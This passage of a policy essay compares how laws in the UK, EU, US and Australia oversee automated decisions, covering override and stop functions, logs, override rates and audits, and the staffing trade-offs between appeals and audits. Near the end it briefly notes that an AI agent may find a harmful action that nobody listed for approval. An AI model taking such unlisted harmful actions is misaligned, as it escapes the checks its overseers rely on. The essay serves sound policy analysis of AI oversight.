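The UK has moved towards individual review without much wider checking. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that since 5 February 2026 the law has made it easier for organisations to make significant decisions by machine alone, much as the Commission has proposed for Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, organisations that do this must tell people about the automated process, hear their side, offer meaningful human intervention and let them contest the result.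 The data protection regulator, the ICO, says there is evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The UK Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*, a private member's bill in the House of Lords, would have required public authorities to assess the impact of these systems and meet transparency standards. Such bills normally lapse when the session of Parliament ends, and this bill's session is over.

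### Which provisions help whom

The table sorts the main provisions by whom they help. "Divides them" means that a provision one side wants could damage something that some or all of the other side cares about.

| Provision | Whom it helps | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers with training and authority | Both | EU AI Act | Law, applies from December 2027 |
| Enough staff, with protection if they overrule the system | Both | Platform Work Directive | Law, for app-based work only |
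| Override and stop functions | Both | EU AI Act | Law, applies from December 2027 |
| Regular tests of those functions in use | Both | None | No known sponsor |
| Logs kept for at least six months | Both | EU AI Act | Law, applies from December 2027 |
| Incident reports | Both | California's SB 53 | Law, for advanced models only |
| Public register of all automated systems | Both | Chaney's framework | Proposal for the Australian government |
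| Published override rates | Both | None | No known sponsor |
| Individual appeals | Mainly present-harms advocates | Colorado's 2026 act | Law, applies from January 2027 |
| Bias audits | Mainly present-harms advocates | US civil-rights groups' letter of July 2026 | Demand |
| Limits on what AI may decide | Mainly loss-of-control advocates | Platform Work Directive's rule on closing accounts | Law, for app-based work only |
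| Duty to keep human skill | Mainly loss-of-control advocates | None | No known sponsor |
| Exemptions for systems fairer than people | Divides them | California's privacy rules, for some hiring and admission tools | Law, applies from January 2027 |
| Customer checks by developers | Divides them | Future of Life Institute's 2023 paper on the AI Act | Proposal |
| State power to suspend a model | Divides them | FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US Congress |

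An oversight law could include the power to override a program's decision, which staff assessing older Australians for home care recently lacked. An assessor visited the person and entered the findings into a program, which calculated how much support the person got. Neither the assessor nor a reviewer could change the result. Someone who asked for a review could wait up to 90 days, and the reviewer could then only assess them again and enter the new details into the same program.

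The government relented only after complaints, an ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Even now, officials can depart from the program's result only in aged care, and only when it is "clearly incorrect".

The power to override an AI system isn't enough if staff are afraid to use it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for making AI applications accountable, notes that oversight depends partly on whether an institution will bear the cost of an override. A case handler who reverses fifty refusals in a month costs the agency money, which is why the directive's protection from dismissal matters. Article 26 of the AI Act has no equivalent protection.

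An agency also needs to know whether it can actually use its stop button. It could switch the system off for one day a month and have staff decide claims without it. Present-harms advocates would learn whether staff can still recognise a valid claim, and loss-of-control advocates would learn whether the agency can function without the system. Few organisations currently have to check this. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that until late 2027, only contracts are likely to determine whether a system has a real human fallback.

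Override rates are harder to interpret. If handlers reverse 1% of recommended refusals, the system may make few mistakes, or the handlers may be failing to catch them. An agency should therefore publish the rate next to an independent estimate of what share of these recommendations are wrong. If that estimate is also about 1%, the handlers may be doing well, but if it is 8%, they are missing at least seven in every eight mistakes.

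Mitchell and colleagues agree that organisations can measure the quality of oversight, but warn that Goodhart's law applies to such measures. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. For example, a manager who needs an acceptable override rate could tell each handler to reverse two refusals a week.

A register should also cover automated systems that don't use AI. Chaney writes that most automated decisions in the Australian government come from software that follows fixed rules. The debts in the Robodebt scandal came from such software too. Anyone who wants to know how many decisions a government has stopped making itself would need to count these, even though loss-of-control advocates may not see much danger in such simple software.

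### Demands that belong mostly to one side

Advocates worried about loss of control could support both individual appeals and bias audits, even though neither shows whether an agency is handing too much of its work to machines. The reason is that a surge in successful appeals can be the earliest sign that a system has gone wrong.

Limits on delegation do more for people worried about gradual disempowerment, because they keep some decisions with humans however good the software becomes. An essay in Noema argues for a general "right to freedom from automation", but accepts that automation can improve services such as licence renewals. Chaney's bill might set quite broad limits of this kind. A machine-written summary on OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), describes the bill as generally preventing agencies from automating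 discretionary judgements, with some exceptions.

A duty to maintain human skill might require each handler to decide one claim in twenty without seeing the AI's recommendation. Appeals would benefit too, because reviewers would stay in practice. The duty probably lacks a sponsor because it costs money every year and helps mainly when a system fails. Unions would be the obvious groups to ask to sponsor it, since it would also protect jobs.

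Somebody would also have to measure delegation across the economy. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) proposes a unit inside the Commission that would publish live figures on junior job vacancies, AI use by occupation, changes in how firms are organised, and workers' share of national income. Because AI companies hold the best usage data, the paper also proposes requiring them to give researchers access. Its focus is the labour market, not who controls the state, but the unit would collect much of the evidence that the theory of gradual disempowerment currently lacks.

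### Provisions that set the aims against each other

Exemptions for accurate systems are the most difficult to agree on. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it ironic that lawmakers insist most strongly on human involvement where the stakes are highest, even though AI has performed well in fields such as health care and transport. On an Oxford law blog, Lobel (2024) went further and proposed frameworks for making AI compulsory where it consistently does better than people. Exempting the accurate benefits AI described earlier would please advocates who care mainly about wrong refusals but alarm those who worry about gradual disempowerment.

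A compromise could exempt the agency from having a person approve each refusal, but still require it to allow appeals, undergo audits and be able to switch the system off. The exemption could expire after two years unless new tests support it. This would not satisfy people who believe every claimant deserves a human decision from the start.

Record-keeping causes another conflict. The customer checks that the Future of Life Institute proposed could help catch someone planning a cyberattack, but a privacy group may see them as a company building files on its users. Logs in a benefits office would contain claimants' incomes, illnesses and family circumstances, so keeping them longer would help investigators but also make a leak worse.

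Logging human oversight also means monitoring the workers who do it. An agency might record how many minutes each handler spends on every file to prove that handlers have enough time, and unions oppose that kind of monitoring elsewhere. Aloisi and De Stefano cite research that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater strain and exhaustion. The law could require agencies to publish figures for each office and forbid them to use the logs to discipline individual handlers.

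Present-harms advocates accept some new state powers. The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes prisoner-profiling AI that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, but still asks the government to set up an AI regulator with strong sanctions. Groups that distrust the police could more easily support a power to suspend dangerous AI if an independent regulator held it, it covered police and welfare systems, and it expired unless a court renewed it. Chaney calls independent oversight one of the most important parts of the Australian framework because Robodebt was already unlawful while it ran, and nobody stopped it.

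### A hypothetical month of appeals and audits

Even provisions whose wording doesn't conflict can compete for the same staff. Each month, a hypothetical benefits agency refuses 50,000 claims and has 2,800 hours of review time, equivalent to roughly 20 full-time reviewers. They spend 30 minutes on each appeal and the remaining time on audits, rechecking randomly chosen refusals at 20 minutes each.

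| | 4% of people appeal | 8% appeal | 8% appeal, with a separate audit budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours spent on appeals | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours left for audits | 1,800 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Audits | 5,400 | 2,400 | 5,400 |
| Total hours needed | 2,800 | 2,800 | 3,800 |

When appeals double, audits fall by more than half. If 11.2% of people appealed, reviewers would have no time for audits at all.

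With fewer audits, present-harms advocates would be less able to detect discrimination. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 5% of the people refused, and audits find that 10% of its refusals were wrong, compared with 5% for everyone else. With 5,400 audits, about 270 would involve that group, and the margin of error around its 10% would be about 3.6 percentage points. With 2,400 audits, about 120 would, and the margin would be about 5.4 points. Because that is larger than the 5-point difference between the groups, the agency could say the difference might be due to chance.

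Loss-of-control advocates would lose an early warning. If a software update introduced a strange new fault that affected one refusal in 1,000, it would hit 50 people that month. The larger set of audits would almost certainly include at least one of them, but the smaller set would have about a 9% chance of missing them all. Appeals may also have doubled because the system got worse, and then the agency would be cutting its audits when it needed them.

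The agency could protect the audits and let appeals wait instead. It would then have 1,000 hours for 4,000 appeals, so half would go unheard. After six months, 12,000 people would be waiting.

A separate audit budget would keep the number of audits at 5,400 however many people appealed. But it wouldn't add reviewers, and in the busier month the agency would need another 1,000 hours of work, or about seven more people. If it didn't hire them, the appeals queue would grow as before. A joint law would therefore need to reserve time for audits and set a deadline for appeals, like the two weeks in the Platform Work Directive, so that the agency couldn't keep up with one by neglecting the other.

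### Cost, delay and false reassurance

Seven more reviewers is a modest cost for an agency of that size, but other organisations will have less to spend. Chaney admits that a "flood of reviews" could burden the government and suggests that some low-risk uses may not need review rights. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. A benefits agency might let software approve simple claims by itself while staff watch the overall figures, since very few people will appeal an approval. It might then have a person decide every refusal that involves a large sum or a vulnerable claimant.

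That arrangement would also limit delay, which matters to someone waiting for rent money. Oversight of AI agents needs a similar arrangement, since constant requests cause approval fatigue as well as delay. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses for approval before actions specified in advance and when it detects something unusual, such as rising costs. A law could list a few such actions, including deleting records and stopping payments. The list would need regular updates, because an agent may find a harmful action that nobody thought to list.

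Lobel's objection that people often make more mistakes than machines is strongest against rules that require a person to review every decision. If software wrongly refuses 2% of claims and the handlers' changes raise that to 3%, the rule hurts claimants. The objection has less force against audits and a working stop function, which leave good decisions unchanged. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly argues that someone who really monitors a system from outside may provide better oversight than someone who automatically approves each result.

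Green's objection that oversight rules can make a bad system look acceptable should worry both sides most. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise policymakers who carelessly add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They want regulators to decide what role the person should play before requiring one. For example, a handler needs evidence and time if the role is to correct errors, and a meeting with the claimant if it is to hear them out.

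A joint law could reduce the false reassurance by requiring the agency to publish its handlers' test results in the public register. Claimants learn very little from an entry stating only that a human checks every refusal. If the entry also showed that handlers caught only 30 of 100 planted mistakes in the latest test, campaigners on both sides could use it to argue for switching off the system.
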